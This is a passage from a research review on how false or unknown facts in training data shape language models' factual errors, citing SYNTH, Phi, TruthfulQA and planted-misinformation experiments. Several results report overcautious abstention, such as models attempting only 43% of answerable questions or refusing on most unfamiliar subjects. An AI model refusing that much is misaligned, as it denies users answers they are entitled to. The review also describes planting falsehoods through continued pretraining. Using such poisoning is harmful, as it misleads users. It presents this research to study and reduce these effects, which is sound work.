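The order of the examples seems to matter. Dang and colleagues tested a remedy called KnownPatch, which trains a model on only unknown facts first and then on known ones. When known facts made up 20% of the data, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts. Training on the same examples in shuffled order gave lower accuracy. The people in the test did not appear in the final examples, so the model recovered facts without being retrained on them. At least some of the old knowledge had therefore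 become inaccessible rather than erased.

Kaplan and colleagues had similar success with self-distillation, which penalises the model when its output probabilities differ from those of an earlier copy of itself. The method reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new ones.

Another option is to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this with half of their examples, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions after 50 passes and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with training without the change, false answers therefore fell from 61% of all questions to about 21%, and correct answers fell from 39% to 34%. Kang and colleagues found that attaching the same number of abstentions to randomly chosen questions instead did not make the model abstain more on unfamiliar ones. Abstention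 training can also make models abstain too often. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), two models trained this way attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions.

### Real instruction data and larger models

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in ordinary fine-tuning data, a set of crowd-written conversations. Qwen 3 4B could not consistently recall about a fifth of the factual claims in them. The researchers made three versions of the data, in which Qwen knew all, half or none of the factual claims, and asked the model trained on each version for 500 short biographies.

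| Known claims in the training data | Biographies refused | Claims that Wikipedia supported | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Removing the unknown claims cut the number of unsupported claims from about 6,500 in the half-known version to 2,500, but it also eliminated many correct ones. Much of the drop came from the model refusing to answer, even though all three versions contained the same number of training refusals. The half-known data gave no better precision than data with no known claims.

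The effect persists in somewhat larger models. Kaplan and colleagues found drops of 11 to 12 points in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-32B lost 74% of its accuracy on the affected attribute after a single pass over unknown facts, while the 1.5B model lost 52%, though the training settings differed. Dang and colleagues did not test models with 70 billion parameters or more, and none of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026. Some developers already take precautions. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining.

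## Models trained on text derived from Wikipedia

A list of invented birthdays can be free of errors, but a model trained only on that list can't answer ordinary questions. A practical way to get closer to an accurate corpus for a general model is to start from Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors ask for sources and correct many mistakes. The French company PleIAs did this to build SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens, and trained several models on it alone. On subjects that the corpus covered, about a fifth of the two largest models' checkable claims still contradicted Wikipedia.

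### How PleIAs built SYNTH

PleIAs began with the roughly 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors list as the most important. According to *It's All Training*, PleIAs then added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry, for a total of 58,698. It used every section of the articles on the 10,000 most important topics, but only the introductions of the other 40,000.

Two models then turned each passage into about 100 exercises. The first, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, read the passage and wrote a question to fit randomly chosen requirements, such as how complex it should be and whether the person asking was an expert. The second received the question, the passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, and wrote reasoning and an answer. PleIAs had fine-tuned both on examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model. The second model could take its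 facts from the passage, but the exercises contain only the question, reasoning and answer, so a model trained on them has to memorise the facts.

A fifth of the questions should get a refusal, a correction or a hedge instead of a confident answer. Of these, half should get a negative result, a quarter are absurd and a quarter are ambiguous. PleIAs included them so that its models would not learn to answer every question.

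### Claims about 500 subjects

PleIAs trained four models on SYNTH. Three are ordinary networks with 56 million, 321 million and 594 million parameters. The fourth is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 1 billion of 13.2 billion.

To measure factual precision, the researchers picked 500 subjects at random from the Wikipedia articles used to make SYNTH and asked each model about them. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split the responses into single claims, such as "Scipio Africanus was a Roman general", then compared each claim with the Wikipedia text and labelled it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Factual precision here is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported or contradicted claims.

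| Model | Training tokens | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 56 million parameters | 180 billion | 16.3% | 21.7% | 42.9% |
| SYNTH, 321 million | 200 billion | 32.4% | 17.3% | 65.1% |
| SYNTH, 594 million | 158 billion | 42.1% | 11.0% | 79.3% |
| SYNTH, mixture of experts | 50 billion | 46.0% | 10.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 31.1% | 16.3% | 65.7% |
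| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 5 trillion | 27.3% | 8.0% | 77.4% |
| OLMoE, mixture of experts | 5.1 trillion | 33.1% | 7.0% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B, mixture of experts | 2 trillion | 36.9% | 7.6% | 82.9% |

The SYNTH models were trained on relatively little text. OLMoE, an open model trained on web data, has about as many active parameters as the SYNTH mixture model but was trained on about 100 times as many tokens. The difference in precision between the two is small and within the margin of error. PleIAs describes its models as having the highest precision in every size class, but both web-trained mixture models scored slightly higher than its own. Training on text derived from an encyclopaedia therefore made learning more efficient, but it did not make the mixture model's checkable claims more accurate than those of the web-trained ones.

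Precision leaves out the inconclusive claims, which made up 44% of the SYNTH mixture model's claims and 60% of OLMoE's. Any of these may be true or false, so if the judge's other labels are right, between 10% and 54% of all the SYNTH model's claims were false. The SYNTH model had more supported claims, but the test favours it because the judge checked claims against the passages PleIAs used to make SYNTH. A web-trained model may state true facts that those passages don't mention.

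### Subjects outside the corpus

The researchers repeated the test on 600 subjects whose articles they had not used. They chose these from Wikipedia's "Good Articles", matching the first 500 subjects in popularity and in the proportion that were people. They also searched all of SYNTH for the titles and found that 302 never occurred. This time they measured precision only on responses in which the model attempted an answer.

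| Subjects | SYNTH mixture model: abstained | SYNTH mixture model: precision | OLMoE: abstained | OLMoE: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In SYNTH's source articles | 20% | 82% | 1% | 83% |
| Outside them | 67% | 62% | 7% | 81% |
| Outside them and never named in SYNTH | 74% | 55% | 12% | 78% |

OLMoE's precision hardly changed, probably because its web data covered many of these subjects. The SYNTH model usually declined to answer, and 38% of the checkable claims it did make were wrong. On subjects that SYNTH never names, 45% were wrong. Few of those errors can be imitative falsehoods, because a text that never names a subject is unlikely to contain false claims about it. The search could miss subjects that appear in SYNTH under another name, as about 60 of the 302 do.

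The SYNTH model still made fewer false claims than OLMoE because it abstained more often and made fewer claims when it did answer. Across the 600 outside subjects, its attempted answers contained 596 contradicted claims, compared with OLMoE's 2,459. They also contained only 960 supported claims, compared with OLMoE's 10,581.

The refusals in SYNTH probably taught the model to abstain, even though PleIAs wrote them before knowing what each model would fail to learn. The mixture model also declined to answer questions on roughly a fifth of the subjects it had been trained on. PleIAs did not compare models trained with and without the refusals, so the effect of the refusals is uncertain.

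The models also partly learned to use the symbols of confidence and doubt in SYNTH's reasoning. When the mixture model's reasoning contained more symbols of doubt than of confidence, Wikipedia supported 41% of all the claims in its answers, compared with 50% when symbols of confidence were more common. For the 56-million-parameter model, the figure was 17% in both cases, although the model made slightly fewer claims when it expressed doubt.

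### The same text in models of different sizes

All four SYNTH models were trained on the same corpus, but 57% of the smallest model's checkable claims contradicted Wikipedia, compared with 18% of the mixture model's. False statements in the shared corpus can't easily explain this difference. The smallest model didn't lack training either, since it was trained on more than three times as many tokens as the mixture model. The difference fits the evidence that small models can store fewer facts.

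Even if the mixture model copied all its errors from SYNTH, copying would explain only about a third of the smallest model's error rate, assuming the smallest model is no more likely than the mixture model to repeat the corpus's mistakes. The true share is probably lower, because some of the mixture model's errors are surely fabrications.

Giving a model access to facts from its own training text is a more direct test of retention. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on eight passes through about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, then had them write biographies. A reference source supported only 14% of the claims made by their largest model, which had 382 million parameters. They also trained a version that could look up facts in a database, which software had compiled from the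 same Wikipedia text, and 32% of its claims were supported. So some of the missing facts had been in the training text, but the first model couldn't produce them from memory.

Two of the models without a database had the same design as OpenAI's older GPT-2 models, which learned from web text. The smaller one scored 10.7%, against 14.6% for OpenAI's version, and the larger one scored 14.4%, against 15.2%. Unsupported claims count as failures here even if nobody can check them, so these scores are not comparable with the precision figures for SYNTH. Zhao and colleagues also caution that comparisons with web-trained models are not entirely fair. The Wikipedia models did much better at completing short factual statements, but their biographies were no more reliable.

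### Plain and rewritten Wikipedia

PleIAs also trained two models with the same design as its 594-million-parameter model, one on about 17 passes through plain English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers until the researchers fine-tuned it on conversations and sample questions. On eight sets of open-ended questions, the SYNTH model then averaged 24.3%, the PDF model 13.5% and the plain Wikipedia model 10.2%.

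Rewriting Wikipedia with another model is unlikely to make it more accurate, so the SYNTH model's lead over the plain Wikipedia model must come mostly from other differences, such as the question-and-answer format, the varied wording and the concentration on fewer articles. Coverage remained a weakness, as the SYNTH model answered only 1.9% of SimpleQA's obscure questions correctly and 10% of the questions in PopQA, another factual test.

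The written-out reasoning in SYNTH seems to matter for some kinds of truthfulness. When PleIAs removed it, kept the same questions and answers, and retrained the model, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, fell from 42.6% to 33.5%. The average on five tests of factual recall changed by only half a point. PleIAs trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the drop.

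Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, separated the effects of repetition and variety more clearly. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the articles relevant to 3,449 SimpleQA questions answerable from Wikipedia. Repeating the original articles raised its accuracy on those questions from 7% to 16%. Paraphrases raised it to 26%, and generated questions and answers to 48%. The best method raised it to 66% by having the model devise its own ways of studying each article, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a fact to related ones, and then use them to write training text.

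Training on the original articles helped least, even though they contained no mistakes from a rewriting model. Missing answers don't explain why some rewriting methods worked better than others, because text from every method contained the answers to most of the questions in a sample of 100. The best methods also produced the most varied text. The smaller model learned slightly less from text written by a 70-billion-parameter model than from its own, although a larger model would probably make fewer factual mistakes.

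Lin and colleagues then extended the method to 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. At first, adding more articles made the model worse at the original questions. Some errors mixed up true facts. When asked who won a particular engineering award in 2010, for example, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year, according to the source article. Making larger parameter updates and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text restored the model's accuracy. Ordinary pretraining text is presumably less accurate than Wikipedia, so the proportion of true statements can't be the only thing that makes a corpus useful for learning facts.

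The final model, WikiExpert-8B, answered 23.5% of all SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 7.3% for the Llama model it was built on. Its score was close to that of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gains were smaller on two less obscure question sets, at 2 and 4 percentage points.

Web training data usually includes Wikipedia, so comparing web-trained models with Wikipedia-trained models doesn't isolate the effect of cleaner text. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) reports that further training a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Wikipedia brought no noticeable gain. The model's accuracy on trivia questions was 34.7% without the extra training and 31.3% with it. The paper suggests that the model had already memorised much of Wikipedia.

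### The Phi models

Microsoft's Phi models were an earlier attempt to replace web text with carefully made material. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), phi-1.5 was trained on about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text in the style of textbooks, plus 7 billion tokens from its predecessor's training data. Models wrote all of this except 6 billion tokens of computer code. Microsoft meant the data to teach common sense and general knowledge, and later emphasized reasoning more.

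Microsoft's researchers eventually brought web text back into their training data. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text. It beat the earlier phi-3 on most benchmarks but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Replacing half of the synthetic text with direct rewrites of web pages narrowed the gap to 7.7 points. The researchers also found that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more. For phi-4, they used web pages for 15% of the training mix and rewritten web pages for another 15%, partly to improve the model's knowledge.

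On SimpleQA, phi-4 scored 3.0, while phi-3 scored 7.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 39.4. Phi-4 scored low partly because Microsoft asked it trivia questions repeatedly and trained it to refuse the ones it usually got wrong. Abdin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that guesses every answer and gets 6% right and 94% wrong. If training changes this to 3% right, 3% wrong and 94% refused, nearly all the false answers disappear, but its score falls slightly. Phi-4 still sometimes invented a biography when asked about a made-up but plausible name.

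These results are better evidence about coverage than about accuracy, because textbook-style exercises leave out most of the obscure facts on the web. Some developers now use both kinds of text. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a small model trained first on about 350 billion tokens of filtered web text for broad knowledge, and then on about 250 billion tokens of SYNTH, mainly so that it would learn to reason with that knowledge.

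### Mistakes in the rewritten text

When PleIAs announced its corpus in *SYNTH* (2025), it said that every factual assertion could be traced to an encyclopaedia article. Some assertions could still be false, because the model that wrote the answers could misread a passage, confuse it with the second passage it received or add something from memory. PleIAs applied formal checks or a judging model to only some parts of the corpus. It also had an automated annotator rate the text for qualities such as educational value, but these ratings don't establish whether each statement is true.

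Wikipedia also has errors, which the 500-subject test can't detect. If an article gives a wrong date and the model repeats it, the judge marks the claim as supported. A SYNTH model that learned one of the rewriting model's mistakes would contradict Wikipedia, and the error would look the same as a fabrication. The contradicted claims therefore include an unknown number of imitative falsehoods.

Abdin and colleagues, who developed Phi-4, found that even minor errors in source material could severely damage the documents a model derived from it, and they put great effort into cleaning their sources. They did not report how much this cleaning reduced Phi-4's false claims.

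PleIAs could measure how false training data affects factual precision by corrupting a known share of SYNTH's answers, retraining the same model and repeating the 500-subject test. Its published comparisons changed the source of the text or removed the reasoning, and they measured benchmark scores instead.

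## Experiments that add or remove false training statements

To measure what share of a model's false assertions accurate training data would prevent, researchers need to train one model on flawed text and another on a corrected version. Several teams have built such pairs for small sets of facts. Their experiments give the clearest evidence that models learn falsehoods from their training data, because the models in each pair differ in little except the accuracy of that data.

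### Twelve false capitals

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued the pretraining of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on text that gave the wrong capital for 12 countries. They trained a second copy of each model on the same text with the right capitals. Training exposed each copy to each country's stated capital 128 times. The false capitals were the 12 true ones assigned to the wrong countries, so each city appeared the same number of times in both texts.

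The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the true and the false capital. For all 12 countries, the false capital was more probable in both models trained on the false text, and the true capital was more probable in both models trained on the true text.

The models' free answers depended on how the question was asked. The falsely trained Llama model named the false capital for 6 countries when asked for just the city and for 11 when asked for a sentence. The falsely trained Gemma model did so for 12 and 11, respectively. The truthfully trained copies never named a false capital. For 10 of Llama's 17 false answers, the true capital scored higher than the false one on the same question, so a test that only compares scores can make a model look more accurate than it is.

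Tian and Rizoiu also built a game, which the training text never mentioned, to find out whether the models would use the false capitals. A board shows eight city cards, one of them the capital of a given country. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers.

| Model | Further training | False capital favoured in direct comparisons | False capital picked in the game | True capital picked in the game |
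|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0 of 12 | 0 of 300 | 299 of 300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | True capitals | 0 of 12 | 2 of 300 | 290 of 300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | False capitals | 12 of 12 | 3 of 300 | 272 of 300 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 0 of 12 | 0 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Gemma 2 9B | True capitals | 0 of 12 | 8 of 300 | 268 of 300 |
| Gemma 2 9B | False capitals | 12 of 12 | 26 of 300 | 205 of 300 |

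The rules of the game explain part of the difference between the two tests. Only four of the seven questions distinguish the true capital from the false one, and the program usually picks the false one only if at least three of those four answers fit it. But the falsehood also had less effect on single questions than in direct comparisons. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, favoured the false capital in every direct comparison after three passes through a text that stated it 1,000 times. On a single question that distinguished the two cities, it gave the answer that fit the false capital on 42% of boards, compared with 27–29% for truthfully trained copies. True facts can be just as hard to use in a new form. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models could recite biographies but not answer questions about them.

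Training on false statements also caused errors that were not in the training text. Gemma picked the wrong card 95 times after false training and 32 times after true training. Of those 63 additional errors, only 18 were the false capital from the training text, and the other 45 were different cities. Llama and Gemma each had only one run of this test, but a larger experiment with eight models and five runs per model had a similar result. Accuracy in the game was 3 to 26 percentage points lower after false training than after true training, while the false capital's share of choices rose by only 2 to 14 points. Counting only the falsehoods that a model copies would therefore underestimate the errors that correct data could prevent.

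Training on a falsehood lowered general knowledge scores barely more than training on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on text that gave Beijing as the capital of Spain and another on text that gave Madrid. On MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the first copy scored 4.4 points below the original model but only 0.3 points below the second copy, so nearly all of the loss came from the additional training itself. A copy trained on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body scored 8.0 points below the original and 0.2 points below a copy trained on the correct side. It favoured the wrong side on all 12 of the researchers' own questions about the spleen's position, yet it answered both MMLU questions about the spleen's location correctly. A good score on a general test is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned a particular falsehood.

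### When false statements compete with true ones

A web corpus that contains a false statement often contains the true one as well. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested the effect of such mixtures by further training Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on true and false statements about 52 well-known facts. The statements imitated news articles, forum posts and other kinds of writing. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%, reaching about 64% in the largest model.

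The share of responses that matched neither answer stayed between about 25% and 35% throughout. Training on false statements therefore replaced correct answers with false ones without making the models noticeably more hesitant. After training on equal numbers of true and false statements, the models still gave the true answer somewhat more often, probably because they had already learned it in pretraining. Answers about concrete, common facts changed more than answers about specialised ones. For example, one model that had correctly said hockey players hit a puck began to say they hit a ball.

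In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with the two smallest Qwen models, the training text included 465 true statements about each capital. With 500 false statements added, the models favoured the false capital in about 55% of direct comparisons, and with 1,000, in all of them. In a separate run with about 90 false statements per country, neither model wrote a false capital in answer to any of 55 questions, but the probability of the false answer's first token rose from below 1% to about 13%. Training on false statements can therefore make a false answer more probable before it becomes the most likely one, and sampling at a higher temperature would probably produce it occasionally.

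A falsehood that is rare in the training data can still affect a model if it appears in a large share of the examples about its subject. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) used a training set of news articles paired with summaries, and replaced "England" with "China" in about half of the summaries that mentioned England. The altered summaries made up only 1.2% of the training examples, but the resulting model wrote "China" for "England" in some summaries of new articles.

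These experiments can't show how often ordinary models adopt false statements. Churina and colleagues' training text covered only the 52 facts, and their models had learned the truth before being trained on the falsehoods. In ordinary pretraining, a model is trained on true and false statements together from the start, along with a great deal of text on other subjects.

### False posts about a real event

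Tian and Rizoiu also used misinformation from real social media posts. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that New South Wales police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had charged only 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. The figure of 183 covered everyone facing any kind of legal action over the fires, including cautions.

The researchers further trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the false posts, which made up less than 2% of its training text. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text only. They ran each kind of training three times and asked each resulting model 12 questions about the fires, ten of which did not mention arson.

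| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text only | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Correcting the posts removed 80% of the false claims about arrests but none of the errors about the number of people charged. Models trained on the corrected posts often wrote that police had charged 14 people, although their training text gave the number as 24. Models trained on neutral text rarely made this mistake, probably because they rarely mentioned charges. A correction can therefore remove an imitative falsehood but leave a fabrication on the same subject.

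After training on the false posts, the model also asserted falsehoods that the posts did not contain. Of the 15 answers that asserted arson arrests, only seven gave 183 as the number. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. Someone who searched the training text for "13 people were arrested for arson" would find no match and might classify the answer as a fabrication, even though the model had learned the false part of the story from the posts.

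In a further experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages used the phrase "arrests for arson", 58% of answers asserted arrests if the number was correct (24), and 67% did if it was 183. When the passages referred to charges instead, no answer asserted arrests with either number. Correcting only the number would therefore have left the main falsehood in place. Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but "arrests for arson" produced more assertions of arrests in all three runs.

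### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Some false statements have little effect because they disagree with one another. Suppose ten web pages give Ruth Ellery's birthday. Five correctly say 9 October, and the other five each give a different wrong date. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives 9 October a probability of 50% and each wrong date 10%. At a temperature near 0, it always answers correctly. If all five wrong pages say 19 October, the model gives each of the two dates a probability of 50%.

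In this example, the model learns the true date without having any tendency to favour the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training also creates such a tendency. The idea behind the title is that a model can store a rule in less space than a long list of exceptions. One correct rule of arithmetic covers every problem, but a model has to memorise random mistakes one by one. Training might therefore favour correct answers over random mistakes, but not over a false rule that is just as simple and consistent.

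Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the mistakes were random. In another, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem contained the same mistake, as if their author had learned a false rule.

Researchers usually test such models by comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one. In the example of the scattered birthdays, that means comparing 50% with 10%, which looks like a strong preference for the truth. Krestnikov's measure instead counts every wrong answer that the procedure for making mistakes could have produced:

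share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong answer) over all possible wrong answers].

For the birthdays, the share is 50%, which correctly indicates no preference.

By this measure, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution a 59.0% share against random mistakes. On the usual test, it ranked the correct solution first in 87.4% of comparisons. Three smaller models had shares below 50%, but the measure is biased against small models because they give some probability to answers that never appeared in training. Against a consistent false rule, the share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% across model sizes, and from 46.7% to 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. So the models had a modest preference for correct solutions over random mistakes, but none over solutions that followed a consistent false rule.

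Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, gave similar results, with shares of about 55–57% against random mistakes and 49–51% against a consistent false rule. When the model could use one digit in a problem to predict which wrong answer it would have, the share fell to 43–45%. The correct solution was still more probable than that wrong answer, and Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the false answers or become less sure of the correct one.

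The difference also appeared when the models wrote solutions to new problems. At 86 million parameters, the model trained on the corpus with random mistakes solved 52.8% of them, and the model trained on the corpus with the false rule solved 35.5%. Half of the solutions in each corpus were wrong, so the difference came from the kind of mistake. Models favoured the false rule more often as it became more common, in 72% of comparisons when it accounted for 60% of the solutions and in 90% when it accounted for 80%.

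The results do not establish that compression is the cause. An earlier version of Krestnikov's study relied on an experiment in which adding a second false rule raised the correct solution's success in the usual test from 47% to 79%. The corrected share stayed at about 48%, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim. The main result also has an unexplained exception. One false rule, which affected only the first multiplication in each problem, lost to the correct solution, whose share was 55.6%.

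These findings suggest that curators should look first for mistakes that many pages repeat in the same form, such as the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and for mistakes in facts that only one page gives. A model is likely to learn the repeated mistakes, and if the only page that gives Ellery's birthday has it wrong, no other pages can outweigh the error. An isolated mistake about a well-documented fact will often do little harm, at least at low temperatures.

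### Correcting a model after it has learned a falsehood

Leaving false statements out of later training does not make a model stop asserting them. Tian and Rizoiu took Llama and Gemma models that they had trained on false capitals for 12 countries, and trained them further on text that did not mention those countries. Llama still gave false capitals for 11 of the countries, and Gemma for all 12. When the further training used the true capitals instead, both models gave the correct capital for all 12.

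Models retrained on true statements could not always use the facts again, even when they answered correctly. In one experiment, researchers replaced all the true statements about certain capitals in a small Qwen model's training text with false ones. The model still picked the right card in more than 80% of games. After further training on the true capitals, it favoured the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but picked the right card in only 11% of games, slightly below chance. Copies that had never been trained on the falsehoods picked the right card in 88% of games after the same further training. The damage was much smaller when the original text contained both true and false statements. The researchers have not explained this difference, but correcting the text before training avoids the risk.

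### Cleaning the data for a single task

The largest improvements from cleaner data come from models that learn one task in which the input supplies the facts. In Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, the task was to describe a restaurant from a short record of its name, location, type of food and other details. Crowd workers had written the training descriptions, and up to 40% of these left something out or added something. The researchers kept the descriptions and used software to correct the records so that they matched. They measured errors as

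slot error rate = (added + missing + wrong details) / all details in the record.

In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) took conversations in which one person answers another's questions using a Wikipedia passage, and paid workers to rewrite the replies that the passage did not support. Ladhak and colleagues removed faulty examples from a collection of *New York Times* articles and summaries, and from the same restaurant data, then retrained their models.

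| Task and model | What counts as an error | Original data | Cleaned data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, TGen (Dušek and colleagues) | Details added, missing or wrong | 15.94% | 0.97% | 94% |
| Restaurants, TGen with a checking step | The same | 4.27% | 0.12% | 97% |
| Restaurants, SC-LSTM | The same | 31.51% | 29.37% | 7% |
| Restaurants, BART (Ladhak and colleagues) | The same | 6.08% | 2.76% | 55% |
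| News summaries, BART | A person's name that is not in the article | 18.05% | 5.24% | 71% |
| Conversations, T5 (Dziri and colleagues) | Replies the passage does not support, according to human judges | 55.8% | 23.2% | 58% |

The most impressive figures have little to do with false assertions, because missing details accounted for 15.77 percentage points of TGen's original 15.94% error rate. Added and wrong details together rose from 0.17% to 0.41% after cleaning, although they fell from 0.17% to 0.10% in the version with a checking step. SC-LSTM, an older design that performed poorly on this dataset, invented many details, and cleaning barely helped it.

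The summaries are better evidence about invented claims. Ladhak and colleagues took 20 summaries in which the model had added a person's name and corrected them by hand. They briefly trained one copy of the model on the corrected summaries and another on the faulty ones. Training examples that the first copy predicted worse than the second had probably encouraged the mistake, so they removed 50,000 of these and retrained the model. The error rate fell from 18.05% to 5.24%. Removing 50,000 examples picked by an older method only lowered it to 17.86%, so the improvement did not come simply from having less data.

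When the researchers instead removed about 23,000 training examples in which software had found a name missing from the article, 7.14% of the new model's summaries still contained such a name. The software missed some names, so imitation may explain some of these cases. The measure checks only whether a name appears in the article, so an added name can still be correct.

The conversations show more clearly that models do not simply reproduce the error rate of their data. For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) audited a sample of replies from the original dataset and found that the passage did not fully support 62% of them. After training on this dataset, GPT-2 gave unsupported replies 81% of the time. Another model, designed to stay close to the passage, did so only 36% of the time, often by copying the passage whether or not it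 suited the conversation. In the rewritten dataset, 5.6% of replies were unsupported, but T5 gave unsupported replies 23.2% of the time after training on it, about four times the rate in the data.

An automatic detector gave a more favourable result for T5, with a drop from 46.5% to 4.3%. But Dziri and colleagues had trained the detector to distinguish supported replies, most of them rewritten, from unsupported originals. It may have partly learned to recognise the style of the rewritten replies, so the human judgements are safer to rely on.

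Both figures count more than false statements. A reply that the passage does not back up counts as unsupported even if it is true, and about half of the unsupported replies in the audit were personal remarks or opinions. One speaker in the original data claimed to love surfing, and the rewritten reply explained that a bot can't surf. The workers also added admissions of ignorance where the passage did not contain the answer. T5 therefore learned from the cleaned data when to abstain as well as how to stay accurate, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

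### Why recalled facts are harder to repair

A model that summarises an article has the facts in front of it, so two of the four causes of false assertions do not apply. It cannot go wrong because the facts were missing from its training data or because it failed to retain them. It can still copy a habit from faulty training examples or misuse the information it has. Cleaning the examples prevents much of the copying, which removes a large share of all errors.

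The habit of following the record is also the same for every input, so an accurate description of one restaurant helps teach a model to describe others accurately. Dziri and colleagues found that the benefit extended to other collections of conversations. On one of these, T5 gave unsupported replies 71% of the time after training on that collection's own data, but 41% after training on the rewritten Wikipedia conversations.

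By contrast, learning that Ellery was born on 9 October does not help a model learn Carla's birthday, so a curator has to correct each fact separately and the model has to retain each correction. Deleting a page with a birthday is also riskier than deleting a summary, because that page may be the only one with the date, while a model can still learn to summarise from the thousands of summaries that remain.

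The datasets in these experiments were also unusually faulty, with errors in up to 40% of the restaurant descriptions and in most of the conversational replies. Ladhak and colleagues warn that their method may help less with carefully curated data, because some errors come from misleading patterns a model has learned rather than from faulty examples. The large reductions are therefore most relevant to chatbots summarising a document or answering from a passage the user supplies. The bushfire experiment is more relevant to facts a model has to recall. In that experiment, the corrected text eliminated most of the false claims about arrests but not the invented numbers.

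## Searching training data for the falsehoods models produce

Experiments with planted errors show that models copy falsehoods, but the researchers chose those falsehoods and knew where they were. To learn how many of an ordinary model's false statements come from its training text, researchers have to start with the statements and look for their sources. Few have done so. Most developers keep their training data secret, and finding a matching sentence doesn't prove that the model learned the error from it.

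### Questions built around misconceptions

The best-known test of copied falsehoods is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer about glass reflecting light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin, Hilton and Evans did not search the training data for these falsehoods.

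The best model tested avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The researchers attribute this to larger models being better at predicting their training text, including the false things that people often write.

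Small models scored as more truthful partly because they gave more irrelevant remarks and answers of "No comment", which the test counts as truthful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which scored models by the probabilities they gave to prepared true and false answers.

The researchers' selection of questions might also have produced the trend. They chose 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. But GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in the selection, showed the same trend. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. The misconceptions therefore seem to have caused most of the errors, rather than the form of the questions.

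Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reports that the most capable models now often score highest and that even base models seem to improve with size. The creators thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version with two choices per question. Chat models scored well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training teaches models not to repeat some of the misconceptions in their training text. Correcting that text may therefore prevent fewer false answers in a finished chatbot than in its base model.

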